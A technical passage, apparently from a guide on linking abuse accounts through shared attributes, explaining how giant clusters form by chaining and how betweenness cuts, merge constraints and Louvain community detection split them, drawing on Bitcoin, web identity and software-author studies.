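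Some hubs don't correspond to anything real. Hightouch's *Supercluster detection*, a guide to software that merges customer records, gives the example of different users whose records share a fake email address. An account graph can have the same problem. If some browsers block the fingerprinting script and the service stores the hash of an empty result, all of those browsers look like one device.

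### Chains

Suppose nine accounts, P to X, share four values:

| Value | Accounts that used it |
|---|---|
| A family's payment card | P, Q, R |
| A library computer | R, S, T |
| A prompt template | T, U, V |
| A hotel's IP address | V, W, X |

No value has more than three users, but all nine accounts are in one component because R, T and V each used two of the values. Rarity weights don't split this component because each value is as rare as card c1. Each link has an ln(N/d) weight of 8.11, well above the threshold of 5 that removed the gateway's links.

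The chain goes wrong because accounts can share a value without having the same operator. If P and R have the same operator, and R and T do too, then P and T must as well. But P and R share only a card, R and T share only a computer, and P and T share nothing. Using connected components means treating each shared value as proof of a common operator, which leads to the conclusion that P and T have the same operator even though no direct evidence links them.

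The longer the chain, the more likely it is to contain a wrong link. If each link independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all four links between P and X are correct is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With 20 links, it would be about 12%.

A chain of links can still join accounts that belong together. Klausen, Marks and Zaman (2016), in *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks*, studied Twitter accounts connected to the Islamic State, whose supporters often opened new accounts after a suspension. Their model compared names and pictures, and linked two accounts if the estimated probability that they had the same user was at least 0.782. In one group of three, the first and third accounts scored only 0.774, but both were linked to the second. All three used the name "Colonel Shaami" and appeared to belong to one person, so the chain correctly joined a pair that the threshold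 had missed. In most of the other groups, every account was linked to every other, which is much stronger evidence of a single user than a chain.

### When a giant component appears

On a large service, fairly few coincidences are enough to join thousands of accounts through rare values. In *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (2001), Newman, Strogatz and Watts worked out when a random bipartite graph has a giant component, meaning one that contains a fixed share of the accounts however large the graph is.

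Let j be the number of values an account used and k the number of accounts that used a value. Both can vary, but the pairing of accounts with values is otherwise random. To find the threshold, we start at one account and count the new accounts we reach at each step.

1. We follow an edge from an account to a value. A value with 20 users has 20 edges, so a random edge is 20 times as likely to lead there as to a value with one user. In general, a value with k users counts k times in the average.
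2. From that value we can reach k − 1 other accounts. With the extra weight for common values, the average is the mean of k(k − 1) divided by the mean of k.
3. Each account we reach has j − 1 other values to follow. By the same argument, the average is the mean of j(j − 1) divided by the mean of j.

Each new account therefore leads to an average of R further accounts, where

R = [mean j(j − 1) / mean j] × [mean k(k − 1) / mean k]

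If R is below 1, each step reaches fewer new accounts than the last, and the search soon ends. The number of new accounts tends to grow when R is above 1, until the search has covered a large part of the graph. In *Random Oxford Graphs*, Blasiak and Durrett (2005) used the same count to prove the threshold for random bipartite graphs in which every node has at least one edge, and showed that below it the largest component grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

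Suppose every account has three values, and each value has either one user or 20. The account part of the formula is (3 × 2)/3 = 2. If a fraction x of the values have 20 users, the mean of k(k − 1) is 380x and the mean of k is 1 + 19x. The threshold is where

2 × 380x / (1 + 19x) = 1

which gives x = 1/741. So a giant component appears once about one value in 741 has 20 users. At that point, only about 8% of the accounts share anything with anyone.

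Newman and colleagues also give formulas for the sizes of the components. In this example they work out as follows:

| Values with 20 users | R | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,501 | 0.5 | the average account is in a component of 2.5 |
| 1 in 825 | 0.9 | the average account is in a component of 14.5 |
| 1 in 741 | 1 | threshold |
| 1 in 361 | 2 | one component contains 12% of all accounts |

On a service with 10 million accounts, the component in the last row would contain about 1.2 million accounts, roughly four in five of those that share any value, although no value has more than 20 users. The change is abrupt, because shared values only have to become a little more than twice as common to get from the second row to the last. A service could use the same linking rule for years without trouble and then pass the threshold by recording one more attribute or lengthening its observation window.

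Larger hubs lower the threshold. If the common values had 1,000 users instead of 20, one value in about two million would be enough.

### How real accounts differ from random ones

Real accounts don't pick their values at random, and Newman and colleagues recommend using the random graph as a baseline for comparison with real networks. They tested the model on several networks. It predicted that company directors would share boards with an average of 14.53 other directors, and the real figure was 14.44. It predicted an average of 16.74 co-authors for physicists, but the real figure was 9.27, probably because physicists keep working with the same people.

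Accounts run by one operator resemble the physicists. In the running example, B and C share a card, a fingerprint and a hash, so all three values lead from B to C. Such repeated links reach fewer new accounts than the formula assumes, which makes a giant component less likely.

Other patterns make a giant cluster more likely. Newman and colleagues found that directors on many boards tend to sit with others who are also on many boards. Similarly, customers who travel a lot or use commercial VPNs may each have many crowded addresses. A search that reaches one of these customers through a crowded address will find more crowded addresses than the formula assumes.

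The formula also fails when there is only one hub. With the ten values per account we assumed earlier, the running example has an R of about 90, almost entirely because of the gateway. But every edge to a common value leads back to the same gateway, so the search stops after reaching its users and the few accounts linked to them. The formula works better for a service with many common values. Even there, it only indicates that a giant cluster is likely, so the service still has to look at its actual components.

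### Identity links on the web

Publishers of structured data on the web can use a link named owl:sameAs to declare that two identifiers refer to the same thing. In *Refining Large Integrated Identity Graphs using the Unique Name Assumption*, Wang, Raad and colleagues studied 558 million such links from a 2015 crawl. The links form 49 million connected components. The largest contains 177,794 identifiers, the second largest contains 21,191, and no other contains more than 5,076.

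The largest component contains 177,794 identifiers, which are very unlikely to all refer to one thing. The researchers checked 28 smaller components by hand, and the most identifiers they found for one thing was 358. If that were the limit everywhere, the largest component would mix together about 500 different things.

The hand-checked sample also shows that a few wrong links can make components unreliable. Between 1.6% and 10% of the links were wrong, depending on how one counts identifiers with an unclear meaning. But between 47% and 68% of random pairs of identifiers from the same component referred to different things. A reviewer who checked only the links would therefore overestimate how reliable the components are.

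Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented chain of links. One link equates Holland, a town in Texas, with the bare identifier "Holland". Another equates that identifier with the French name for the Netherlands, and further links lead to the Dutch and English names. The component therefore treats the town and the country as the same place. The ambiguous identifier connects the two, as an account shared by two people would connect them.

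### Bitcoin addresses

Bitcoin users can create as many addresses as they like, so investigators try to group the addresses that one person or company controls. They usually assume that if one transaction spends money from several addresses, the same person or company controls them all. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, draw this as a bipartite graph of addresses and transactions, which is very similar to an account-attribute graph.

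Only one cluster had more than 10 million addresses. It started with Mt. Gox, an exchange that for a time let customers import the private keys to their own addresses. An imported address could then appear in the same transaction as the exchange's addresses, and the clustering rule would add it to the exchange's cluster, along with any other addresses already linked to it.

Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, got a far larger cluster by adding a second kind of link. A Bitcoin payment has to spend whole amounts received earlier, so the payer's software usually returns the surplus as change, often to a new address. Investigators who can tell which address received the change can link it to the payer. Möser and Narayanan trained a classifier to do this and accepted only its most confident predictions. At that setting, it mistook a payment for change 0.044%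 of the time.

Adding these links produced a cluster of 223.9 million addresses. The researchers had labels for 273 clusters belonging to distinct services, such as exchanges and gambling sites, and 113 of them ended up in this one cluster. The classifier's error rate was tiny, but it was applied to about 300 million transactions. If that rate held throughout, the classifier would have mistaken roughly 130,000 payments to someone else for change, and each mistake could join two unrelated clusters. Most merges involved at least one very small cluster and did little harm on their own. A few joined two large ones, as could easily happen with two exchanges whose customers constantly pay each other.

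A simpler rule, which treats an address as a change address if it has been used only once, did even worse. It merged 177 of the labelled clusters into one cluster of 298.4 million addresses.

Other currencies and newer studies show similar problems. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone, 2025) reports an average of about five addresses per cluster, after excluding unlinked addresses and clusters with more than 1,000 members. But nine clusters had more than 200,000 addresses each. Size alone doesn't prove that these are mistakes, since a large company can control a huge number of addresses. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) still lists merges based on a single transaction as a cause of collapsed clusters.

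### Near-duplicate text

Companies that train language models remove near-duplicate documents from their data, often with MinHash. To avoid comparing every pair, they divide each document's MinHash values into bands and put documents that agree on a whole band into the same bucket. A document has several bands, so it can be in several buckets. Many systems then merge all overlapping buckets and keep one document from each merged group.

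LLM360, a group that develops open language models, argues that merging overlapping buckets is a mistake, because documents in the same bucket are probably similar but documents in different buckets may not be. A long enough chain of two-document buckets could make the system keep only one document out of thousands, even though many of them share no bucket.

In a collection of 1.62 billion web documents, the largest merged group had 28.8 million. LLM360 replaced the merging step with a method that keeps at most one document per bucket, and also repeated the hashing with different random seeds. In its best-performing setup, the largest group shrank to under 1.9 million, and the system kept 64 million more documents. Because LLM360 changed two things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from avoiding chains. We also don't know how many of the additional documents were distinct.

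This problem can occur twice in an account graph, first among texts and then among accounts. If a service merges overlapping buckets and uses each merged group as one attribute value, the chain of texts becomes a single content label with a very high degree. That label then acts as a hub, joining every account that submitted any text in the chain.

### The damage to an investigation

Real campaigns are hard to find inside a giant cluster. In the running example, the two operators' seven accounts make up 0.7% of the cluster. A reviewer who examined 50 accounts at random would have about a 70% chance of missing all seven. Even a reviewer who found one or two could not tell from the cluster that there were two operators or which accounts belonged to each.

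A giant cluster also puts innocent customers under suspicion. Suppose the service has already flagged account A and follows Blumenfeld's tutorial in labeling every other account in A's component as a risk. It would label 1,004 accounts, of which three belong to A's operator, three to the other operator and 998 to innocent customers.

In Bitcoin, bad clustering can also assign money to the wrong people. Möser and Narayanan compared their predictions with the simpler change rule's on 81.1 million transactions. The two methods disagreed on only 1.9 million, but the difference in the amounts came to $38.7 billion. The comparison doesn't show which method was right each time, but an investigator tracing stolen money could reach very different conclusions depending on which method they used.

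Reviewing the whole cluster becomes impractical as it grows. At two minutes per account, the 1,005 accounts in the running example would take 33 hours. The 1.2 million accounts in the random example would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

Operators can take advantage of this. Bitcoin users already use CoinJoin to combine several people's payments in one transaction, so that the usual rule wrongly groups their addresses. On an AI service, an operator could log in through a busy mobile gateway or paste in a popular prompt to link their accounts to many unrelated ones. In the running example, D and E each had to use the gateway only once to put all seven accounts in a cluster with 998 innocent customers.

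## Preventing and splitting giant clusters

Deleting the gateway g1 from the running example leaves two clusters that match the two operators. A large service has no such easy fix, because thousands of values may each hold part of a giant cluster together. Mockus describes splitting one in unusual detail, including the experiments that failed. The study uses 107 million author identities from World of Code, a collection of nearly 6 billion recorded changes to software. Each change carries its author's name and email address as free text, so one developer can appear under several identities. Claude designed and ran the experiments under Mockus's direction.

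These identities belong to software developers, not misuse accounts. Most developers aren't hiding, and few have more than a handful of identities, whereas an operator may run thousands of accounts and invent a name for each. The underlying problem is the same for misuse accounts, but these differences mean the exact thresholds don't carry over.

Mockus first linked likely matches within each software project, which gave 49.8 million links. Union-find then put 111,926 identities into one cluster. With a later set of links, the largest cluster had 170,431 identities, so the experiments have two different starting points. Mockus counted the clusters with exactly two members to see whether a remedy also destroyed correct links, because most of these clusters are presumably one person's two identities.

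### Limits on individual identities

The first remedy was an information cutoff. Mockus allowed two identities to merge only if each had a summed rarity score above it. Low cutoffs did little because one rare email address, worth about 18 points, was enough to pass them. At a cutoff of 64 the giant cluster dissolved, but the number of two-member clusters fell from 9.60 million to 2.14 million. The score can't distinguish a meaningless identity from a real person who filled in few fields.

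Mockus then tried barring suspicious identities from merging with any others. One limit was on an identity's spread, the number of separate projects in which it appeared, and another was on its degree, the number of other identities directly linked to it.

| Identities barred from merging | Number barred | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 111,926 |
| Degree of 1,000 or more | 54 | 71,172 |
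| Degree of 100 or more | 19,265 | 50,780 |
| Degree of 50 or more | 56,987 | 20,635 |
| Degree or spread of 100 or more | 42,110 | 25,957 |

The number of two-member clusters stayed at about 9.60 million throughout, so these limits did little harm. Each stricter limit removed the most connected bridges, but less conspicuous ones still held the giant cluster together. After the combined limit in the last row, the main remaining bridge was an address from a Cloudflare email relay, with moderate degree and spread.

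High degree was still strong evidence of a false link. For 2.6 million links, both identities contained a GitHub account number, which showed whether they belonged to the same account. Of these links, 5.7% were false when both identities had a degree below 10, but 99.8% were false when the higher of the two degrees was between 100 and 499.

This finding probably doesn't apply to misuse accounts. A developer rarely has a hundred identities, so an identity linked to a hundred others is almost certainly linked to some that belong to other people. But if an operator pays for 500 accounts with one card, each account is correctly linked to the other 499.

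### Scoring every link

A limit on an identity removes its correct links along with the false ones, so Mockus next trained a classifier to label each link separately. The training data were the links with GitHub account numbers, and the features were which fields matched, how rare the matching values were, and how many partners each identity had. The classifier was 95.2% accurate on held-out links, compared with 88.6% for labeling every link correct.

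Mockus applied the classifier to all 49.8 million links and kept those above a single probability threshold. The giant cluster remained at a threshold of 0.5 and broke up at 0.7, but at 0.7 the number of two-member clusters had fallen to 7.78 million and 2.6 million identities had lost all their links.

A higher threshold removed so many good links because the worst links had high scores. The strangers in the giant cluster had exactly the same placeholder email address, and the classifier could not distinguish this from one person using a real address under two names. An account classifier would have the same weakness if a thousand browsers produced the same meaningless fingerprint.

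### Rare values that strangers share

Mockus calls such values "bad high-quality attributes" because they are rare enough to look identifying but don't identify anyone. To find them, Mockus counted the distinct personal names that appeared with each email address. A real address normally appears with one name, perhaps in several spellings. The address you@example.com, which comes from a configuration template, appeared with 69,291 names. The Cloudflare relay address that helped hold the giant cluster together appeared with only 171, so a search for extremely common values could easily have missed it.

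About 3.84 million addresses appeared with three or more names, but many were real. For example, a Chinese developer whose address is a nine-digit number might write their name in four ways. Mockus therefore blocked obvious placeholders at three names and most other suspicious addresses at ten, which gave a list of 91,432.

Some blocked addresses were defaults, such as root@localhost, and others were masks that people had chosen to protect their privacy. Sharing either kind is not enough reason to join identities. Mockus would link identities that share a default if later evidence supported it, but would leave those behind a privacy mask unlinked out of respect for people's choice. A service investigating abuse might not accept the rule for privacy masks, since an operator can use the same mask.

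Blanking the addresses removed 403,635 links and slightly increased the number of two-member clusters, so it seems to have cut very few correct links. The giant cluster remained. Mockus also blanked bad usernames and personal names, 5.46 million fields in all, and the cluster shrank by only 6.4%, from 170,431 members to 159,483. Its members were connected in several ways, so removing one shared value usually left another path between them.

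Counting names won't work well for misuse accounts, because one operator can register a card or device under hundreds of invented names. An account service could instead count something that costs money to vary. Suppose 600 accounts share a device fingerprint (the numbers are invented). If they use 580 cards issued in 40 countries, the fingerprint is probably a common configuration or an empty result. If they use 12 cards, one operator is much more likely. This is an inference from the software data, and an operator with a large supply of virtual or stolen cards would defeat it. The service should treat a high count as a reason to examine the shared value before using it, not as proof that the accounts are unrelated.

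### Betweenness and articulation points

The remedy that finally dissolved the giant cluster used the graph's structure and ignored the attribute values. An articulation point is a node whose removal splits a connected component. In the running example's bipartite graph, the giant cluster has four of them: g1, D, E and h2. Removing g1 separates the two operators. But an articulation point can also be a correct connection, as with h2, whose removal cuts G off from E and F even though all three have the same operator.

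A depth-first search can find every articulation point in one pass. It follows edges as far as possible before turning back, and numbers the nodes in the order it reaches them. For each node, it checks whether the nodes first reached through it have an edge back to a node numbered before it. If the search starts at A and reaches g1 through D, no node beyond D has such an edge, so D is an articulation point.

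Betweenness measures how much of the graph's traffic would pass through a node if everyone took the shortest route. The betweenness of node v is

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between nodes s and t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers all pairs that don't include v. If two shortest paths connect a pair and one goes through v, the pair adds a half.

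The gateway has a betweenness of 504,501, counting only paths between accounts. The cluster contains 504,510 pairs of accounts, and the nine whose paths don't go through the gateway are the nine pairs that share an operator. Account D has the next highest betweenness, 3,003, because every path from A, B or C to the rest of the cluster goes through it.

About 28% of the nodes in Mockus's giant cluster, nearly 48,000 identities, were articulation points. That is too many to bar, so Mockus ranked the identities by betweenness and removed them from the top. Computing exact betweenness is slow because it requires the shortest paths from every node, so Mockus estimated it from a sample of 4,000 starting nodes, which took about 11 minutes.

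| Identities removed | Largest remaining cluster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 170,431 |
| 100 | 141,720 |
| 1,000 | 49,306 |
| 2,000 | 7,268 |
| 5,000 | 1,813 |

When Mockus barred the top 2,000 from merging in the full dataset, the largest cluster again had 7,268 members. The number of two-member clusters rose by 1,267, and 5,722 more identities were left on their own.

Only 32 of the 2,000 had a blocked email address, so checking values would have missed nearly all of them. Some were obvious junk. One had a name and address made up of programming symbols and lay on about a quarter of the sampled shortest paths. Many others looked like ordinary people named Kim, Lee or Smith, linked in long chains through their surnames. Barring them also removes their correct links.

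Betweenness shows where a cluster can be divided but not which links are false. In the chain of nine accounts from P to X, the library computer and the prompt template tie for the highest betweenness, since each lies on the path between 23 of the 36 pairs of accounts. They would tie even if the false link were the family's card. If an operator used one account to set up two separate batches of accounts, that account might have the highest betweenness in the campaign, and barring it would split the campaign in two.

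In an account-attribute graph, investigators can bar an attribute value without barring any accounts, which Mockus's graph of identities did not allow. Barring g1 removes only the gateway links, while barring account D would also separate D from A, B and C.

### Pruning what remains

The cut left ten fragments with at least 1,000 identities each. Most contained people who shared a first name, such as David or Michael. Within these fragments only, Mockus then removed links that the link classifier had given a probability below 0.5. The largest remaining piece had 1,942 members, and about 46% of the identities ended up in pieces of 100 or fewer.

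The same classifier had done great damage when Mockus applied it everywhere. Here it could affect only 29,315 identities, or 0.03% of the total, and nearly all of them were already in clusters that were plainly wrong. It still separated work and personal addresses under the same rare surname that probably belonged to one developer. It also failed to break up most of a group of Korean developers named Kim and a group of students at one institute, because their shared addresses and email domains looked like strong evidence.

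For the next version, Mockus barred the top 5,000 identities and kept the pruning. No remaining piece of the giant cluster had more than 1,000 members, and the number of identities on their own had risen by only 16,741 from the start.

### New links can undo the cut

This cautious version found only 44% of the true matches in a set of human-rated pairs. To find more, Mockus added links between identities in different projects, again using the classifier to choose them. With a threshold of 0.5, a giant cluster formed again, with 2.3 million members, far more than the original. The 5,000 identities were still barred, but the new links went around them.

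Raising the threshold to 0.9 left 30.8 million new links and a largest cluster of 3,862. The map now included 65% of the true matches, with a slightly lower proportion of false ones. Mockus solved the problem with a stricter requirement for links rather than a new cut, and from then on checked cluster sizes before accepting any new source of links.

A cut is valid only for the graph used to compute it. If an account service adds an attribute type or lengthens its observation window, it should recompute betweenness and check the largest clusters before anyone acts on the results.

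### Filtering links between advertisements

In their sex advertisement study, Freeman and colleagues removed links without barring any nodes. They had about 10 million advertisements from nine websites, posted over three months in 2022. Their graph connected the text of each advertisement to its images and phone numbers. One giant component contained 57% of the 7.75 million nodes.

Freeman and colleagues didn't know who had written each advertisement, so they had no labeled data for training a classifier. They assumed that the smaller components were correct and used them to create training examples. They treated two advertisements from the same small component as having the same author, and two from different components as having different authors. A language model converted each advertisement's text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and the classifier used the similarity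 of two lists to estimate the probability that the same person wrote both texts.

The researchers linked texts in the giant component that shared an image or phone number, then removed every link between texts with a probability below 0.7 of coming from the same user. The giant component shrank from 57% of the graph to 18%, and the number of components rose from 143,489 to 291,530.

The remaining component still had about 1.4 million nodes, and nobody checked how many of the new components were correct. The filter also scores a link only by the wording of the texts, even if they share a phone number. In a small published sample of the training data, the two pairs labelled as the same user scored 0.15 and 0.69, so the filter would have removed both links. An account service that copied the method could remove the link between two accounts that share a card because their prompts were about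 different things. It would be safer to use such a filter only on soft links.

Freeman and colleagues compared their filter with an older method that deletes the nodes with the highest betweenness. The filter shrank the giant component more on eight of the nine sites, and the older method did not finish within a day on the combined data. These results seem to contradict Mockus's, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the older method probably didn't run as described. On one site, deleting at least the top quarter of the giant component's nodes by betweenness reportedly shrank the component by 0.2% of the graph, although those nodes alone would make up nearly 6% of the graph.

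### Checking a merge before making it

A service can also block false merges during clustering. Möser and Narayanan prevented most of the collapse in their Bitcoin clusters by adding constraints to union-find. When their classifier was very confident that a payment had gone to someone else, they recorded that the payer's cluster must not merge with the recipient's. Union-find checked these records before each merge and skipped 413,608 merges that conflicted with them.

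The cluster around the Mt. Gox exchange then had 14.5 million addresses instead of 223.9 million, and the researchers found only seven cases in which two labelled services had merged. They accepted that the constraints would also block some correct merges.

Good constraints are harder to find for accounts. A shared IP address probably shouldn't be enough to merge two accounts that have passed identity checks as different people. But if different names or countries blocked a merge, an operator could keep accounts apart by filling in the registration form differently.

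*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs no such records. When a link would join two groups of records, the system picks up to three typical members of each and compares every pair across the groups. One clear mismatch blocks the merge. In the running example, the gateway link between D and E would make the system compare, say, A, B and C with E, F and G. None of the nine pairs shares anything, so the groups would stay separate.

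On a benchmark with 5 million records, a cautious method that didn't chain links together grouped pairs correctly 50% of the time. Connected components reduced this to 0.1%, and the check restored it to 50%. On a set of music records, where the cautious method was right 51% of the time, the check reached only 23%. The check can't do much if the comparisons are unreliable. Like complete linkage, it would also split up the accounts of an operator who changes cards and devices every month.

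Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, try to recover links that cautious methods lose. They drop weak links, cluster the rest, and then merge any two disconnected clusters that have at least one very strong link between them. On 6.9 million South African laboratory records, this procedure improved a combined accuracy score by 0.5 to 2.8% for three of the best algorithms. But a single strong link is again enough to merge two clusters, so a placeholder value like those in Mockus's data could recreate the giant cluster.

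### Simpler safeguards and what they miss

A degree cap ignores any attribute value used by more than a set number of accounts. A cap of 100 would remove the gateway from the running example. It would also discard a card that paid for 101 accounts, along with all 5,050 links between them, even though such a card may be the investigators' best lead. The service can avoid this by sending cards above the cap to a reviewer and by setting different caps for cards and addresses.

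Credentials also need a cap on how many identities can share them, even the private cryptographic keys that developers use to sign their work, which seem like ideal evidence of identity. GitHub signs changes made through its website with its own key, and Mockus found that key on 30.4 million author identities. Dropping keys with more than 50 authors removed only 0.45% of all keys.

Even a key with just two identities was weak evidence by itself that both belonged to one person. The existing map had kept the two identities apart for 32,192 such keys, and only 28% of these pairs had a similar name or address to support merging them. Mockus concluded that each remaining pair was two people sharing a key, though some may be one person with two very different identities.

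A cap doesn't stop chains, since a giant cluster can form even if no value has more than 20 users. Requiring linked accounts to share two independent types of attribute works better. In the chain from P to X, no two accounts share more than one value, so all the links disappear. In the running example, this rule keeps A, B, C and D together and separates them from the gateway's other users. It also keeps E with F but loses G, which shares only a content hash with them.

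Requiring two kinds of match before linking accounts greatly reduces both false and correct links. Suppose any two accounts run by the same operator have a 50% chance of sharing a card and a 50% chance of sharing a device, while for two unrelated accounts each chance is one in 1,000. If card and device matches are independent within each group, accepting either kind of match links 75% of the operator's pairs and about one in 500 unrelated pairs. Requiring both kinds of match links 25% of the operator's pairs and one in a million unrelated pairs.

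Real attributes are often correlated, as when identical office laptops share one address, so the protection is usually weaker than this. The rule can also miss everything if an operator divides tactics among accounts, as it would have missed the groups that Elmas and colleagues found on X.

A growth alarm detects sudden changes without altering the linking rules. Hightouch's software flags a value that links an unusually large number of records in one cluster, quarantines it and reruns the clustering without it. Until a person decides whether to keep or block the value, existing clusters don't change, but new records can't join through it. If several reruns don't solve the problem, the software rejects the update and keeps the previous graph.

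The service loses no links until the alarm goes off. After that, it misses every new account that only the quarantined value would have linked. A fast-growing campaign on one card can trigger the alarm just as a mobile gateway can, and a slow review would give the campaign's operator time to add more accounts.

Hightouch's rule also depends on finding one value that links many records, so it could miss a chain of rare values. To catch such chains, a service can also track the size of its largest clusters. In the running example, the largest cluster would jump from four accounts to 1,005 on the day the gateway entered the graph. A cluster that grew by 2% a day would pass a daily check but be about 80% larger after a month, so the service should also compare its clusters with those of several weeks earlier.

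## Louvain community detection

The remedies in the last section remove links or block merges so that the gateway doesn't join the two operators' accounts. Community detection can leave the weak link in place, because it looks for groups with more link weight inside them than expected by chance. The Louvain method, one of the most popular algorithms for this, searches for the division of the graph with the highest modularity.

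### Modularity

Modularity is a score for a division of a graph into groups. For a graph with weighted links, it is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

- Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between accounts i and j, or 0 if they have none.
- kᵢ is the sum of account i's link weights.
- m is the total weight of all links. Every link counts towards the k of two accounts, so all the k values add up to 2m.
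- kᵢkⱼ/2m is the weight that chance would put between i and j. Imagine cutting every link in half and joining the halves at random. Account j owns a fraction kⱼ/2m of the halves, so it should receive that fraction of i's weight.
- δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count.

It is easier to calculate modularity one group at a time. If the links inside a group have a total weight of W, and the k values of its accounts add up to K, the group contributes

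W/m − (K/2m)²

We can calculate this for accounts A to G with Newman's weights, 1/(d − 1), leaving out the gateway's other 998 users for now. B and C share c1, f1 and h1, so their link weighs 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.33. The links among A, B, C and D add up to 5 and those among E, F and G to 2.5, while the gateway link between D and E weighs 0.001. The total weight, m, is 7.501.

| Group | W | K | W/m | (K/2m)² | Contribution |
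|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5 | 10.001 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| E, F, G | 2.5 | 5.001 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 |

The division into two groups therefore scores about 0.44. If we merge all seven accounts into one group, W equals m and K equals 2m, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Seven groups of one account each have no internal links and score −0.16.

### How Louvain searches

There are 877 ways to divide seven accounts into groups and about 52 trillion ways to divide 20, so an algorithm can't check them all. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, proposed a fast search that usually finds a good division but doesn't guarantee the best one. Other researchers later named it after the authors' university, in the Belgian town of Louvain-la-Neuve. It works like this:

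1. Put every account in a community of its own.
2. Take the accounts one at a time. Remove the account from its community, calculate the gain in modularity from placing it in each community it has a link to, and put it where the gain is largest. If no move improves on its old community, put it back. Keep going through the accounts until a whole round passes without a move.
3. Collapse each community into a single node. The links between two communities become one link with their total weight, and the links inside a community become a loop from the new node to itself.
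4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller graph until nothing moves.

The gain from placing a single account i in a community is

ΔQ = kᵢ,ᵢₙ/m − kᵢΣₜₒₜ/(2m²)

where kᵢ,ᵢₙ is the total weight of i's links to the community and Σₜₒₜ is the sum of the k values of the accounts already there. (In the formula printed in the 2008 paper, the first term comes out half as large, which doesn't match the paper's own definition of modularity.)

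For example, suppose B and C are already together when D's turn comes. D has a link of 0.833 to each of them, so kᵢ,ᵢₙ is 1.667. D's own k is 2.001, and B and C have a k of 3 each. The gain is

1.667/7.501 − (2.001 × 6)/(2 × 7.501²) ≈ 0.2222 − 0.1067 = 0.1155

If D joined E instead, the first term would be only 0.0001 and the second 0.0356, so modularity would fall. D therefore joins B and C. Here is the whole of step 2 if we take the accounts in alphabetical order:

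| Account | What happens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | joins B (tied with C) | 0.058 |
| B | leaves A and joins C | 0.040 |
| C | stays with B | |
| D | joins B and C | 0.116 |
| E | joins F | 0.164 |
| F | stays with E | |
| G | joins E and F | 0.098 |
| A, second round | joins B, C and D | 0.124 |

The gains total 0.60 and raise modularity from −0.16 to 0.44. Step 3 then collapses the two communities into two nodes with a link of 0.001 between them. Merging them would lower modularity to 0, so the algorithm stops with the correct answer.

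Merging the two groups would raise modularity only if the link between D and E weighed more than 2√(5 × 2.5), or about 7.1, which would take about 7,000 shared gateways. This protection against merging weakens as the rest of the graph grows. The problem is called the resolution limit, and the next section explains it.

Louvain is fast because the modularity gain from moving an account depends only on that account's own links and a running total for each community. In 2008, it took 152 minutes to divide a graph of 118 million web pages. Blondel and colleagues also tried it on the phone calls of 2.6 million Belgian customers. It found 36 communities with more than 10,000 customers, and in all but one of them, over 85% of the customers spoke the same language. The algorithm had no information about language, so this is good evidence that it can find real social groups. But French and Dutch speakers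 form very large groups, and the result may not carry over to a misuse campaign of only seven accounts.

Louvain produced six levels of communities on the phone network, because each collapse creates a new level. If a service stores every level, an analyst can open a suspiciously large community and look at the smaller ones that were merged to form it.

A high modularity score doesn't prove that the groups are real. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in a retrospective also called *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, warn that methods based on modularity find communities even in random graphs.

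### Why the order of accounts matters

The first two values in the chain of nine accounts are the family's card, which P, Q and R used, and the library computer, which R, S and T used. In the graph of just these five accounts, every link weighs 0.5, so R is tied as strongly to P and Q as to S and T. Modularity is 0.11 whichever pair R joins.

If Louvain starts with P, P and Q join each other and R joins them. S and T then form their own community. When Louvain returns to R, moving it to S and T would gain nothing, so R stays. If Louvain starts with T and works backwards, R ends up with S and T. A reviewer who sees only the final communities can't tell that the order of the list decided R's place.

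In larger graphs, the order can affect more than ties. Accounts can move freely during step 2, as B did when it left A. But after a collapse they can move only as a block, so the algorithm can't take back an early mistake. (Such moves can even leave a community in disconnected pieces, which the Leiden method in the next section prevents.)

In their first tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order had little effect on the modularity score. But the order can still change who is grouped together, since the two divisions of P to T have the same score and put R with different people. Most implementations pick a random order, so two runs on the same data can disagree. Fixing the order makes the result repeatable but no more likely to be right. A service can instead run Louvain many times with different orders and treat accounts that keep switching communities as uncertain.

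### Bringing back the gateway

When we restore the gateway's other 998 users, Louvain with Newman's weights divides the 1,005 accounts into three communities: A to D, E to G, and the 998 innocent customers. This division is exactly right, but its modularity is only 0.03 because the customers' community contains almost all the weight in the graph. A service therefore shouldn't judge its clusters by a fixed modularity threshold.

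The choice of weights matters more than this example suggests. Even under inverse document frequency, which gives the gateway most of D's link weight, Louvain puts D with A, B and C. D's links to the 998 customers weigh 2,298 in total, but the gateway dominates the graph so much that the weight expected by chance is higher, about 2,335.

If the graph contained 100 such gateways, each with its own users and the same link weights, the weight expected by chance would fall to about 23, and D would join the crowd. With Newman's weights, D would still join A, B and C at first, but the next pass would merge all four into the crowd because of the resolution limit. On a large service, crowded addresses therefore have to be dealt with before running Louvain.

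### EvilCohort

Spammers often work through a botnet, a network of computers that they have infected with malware. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) applied Louvain to accounts and IP addresses to find the accounts that botnets use. A botnet's owner has a limited number of infected computers and accounts. It makes sense to have several computers log in to each account, so that losing one computer doesn't put the account out of use.

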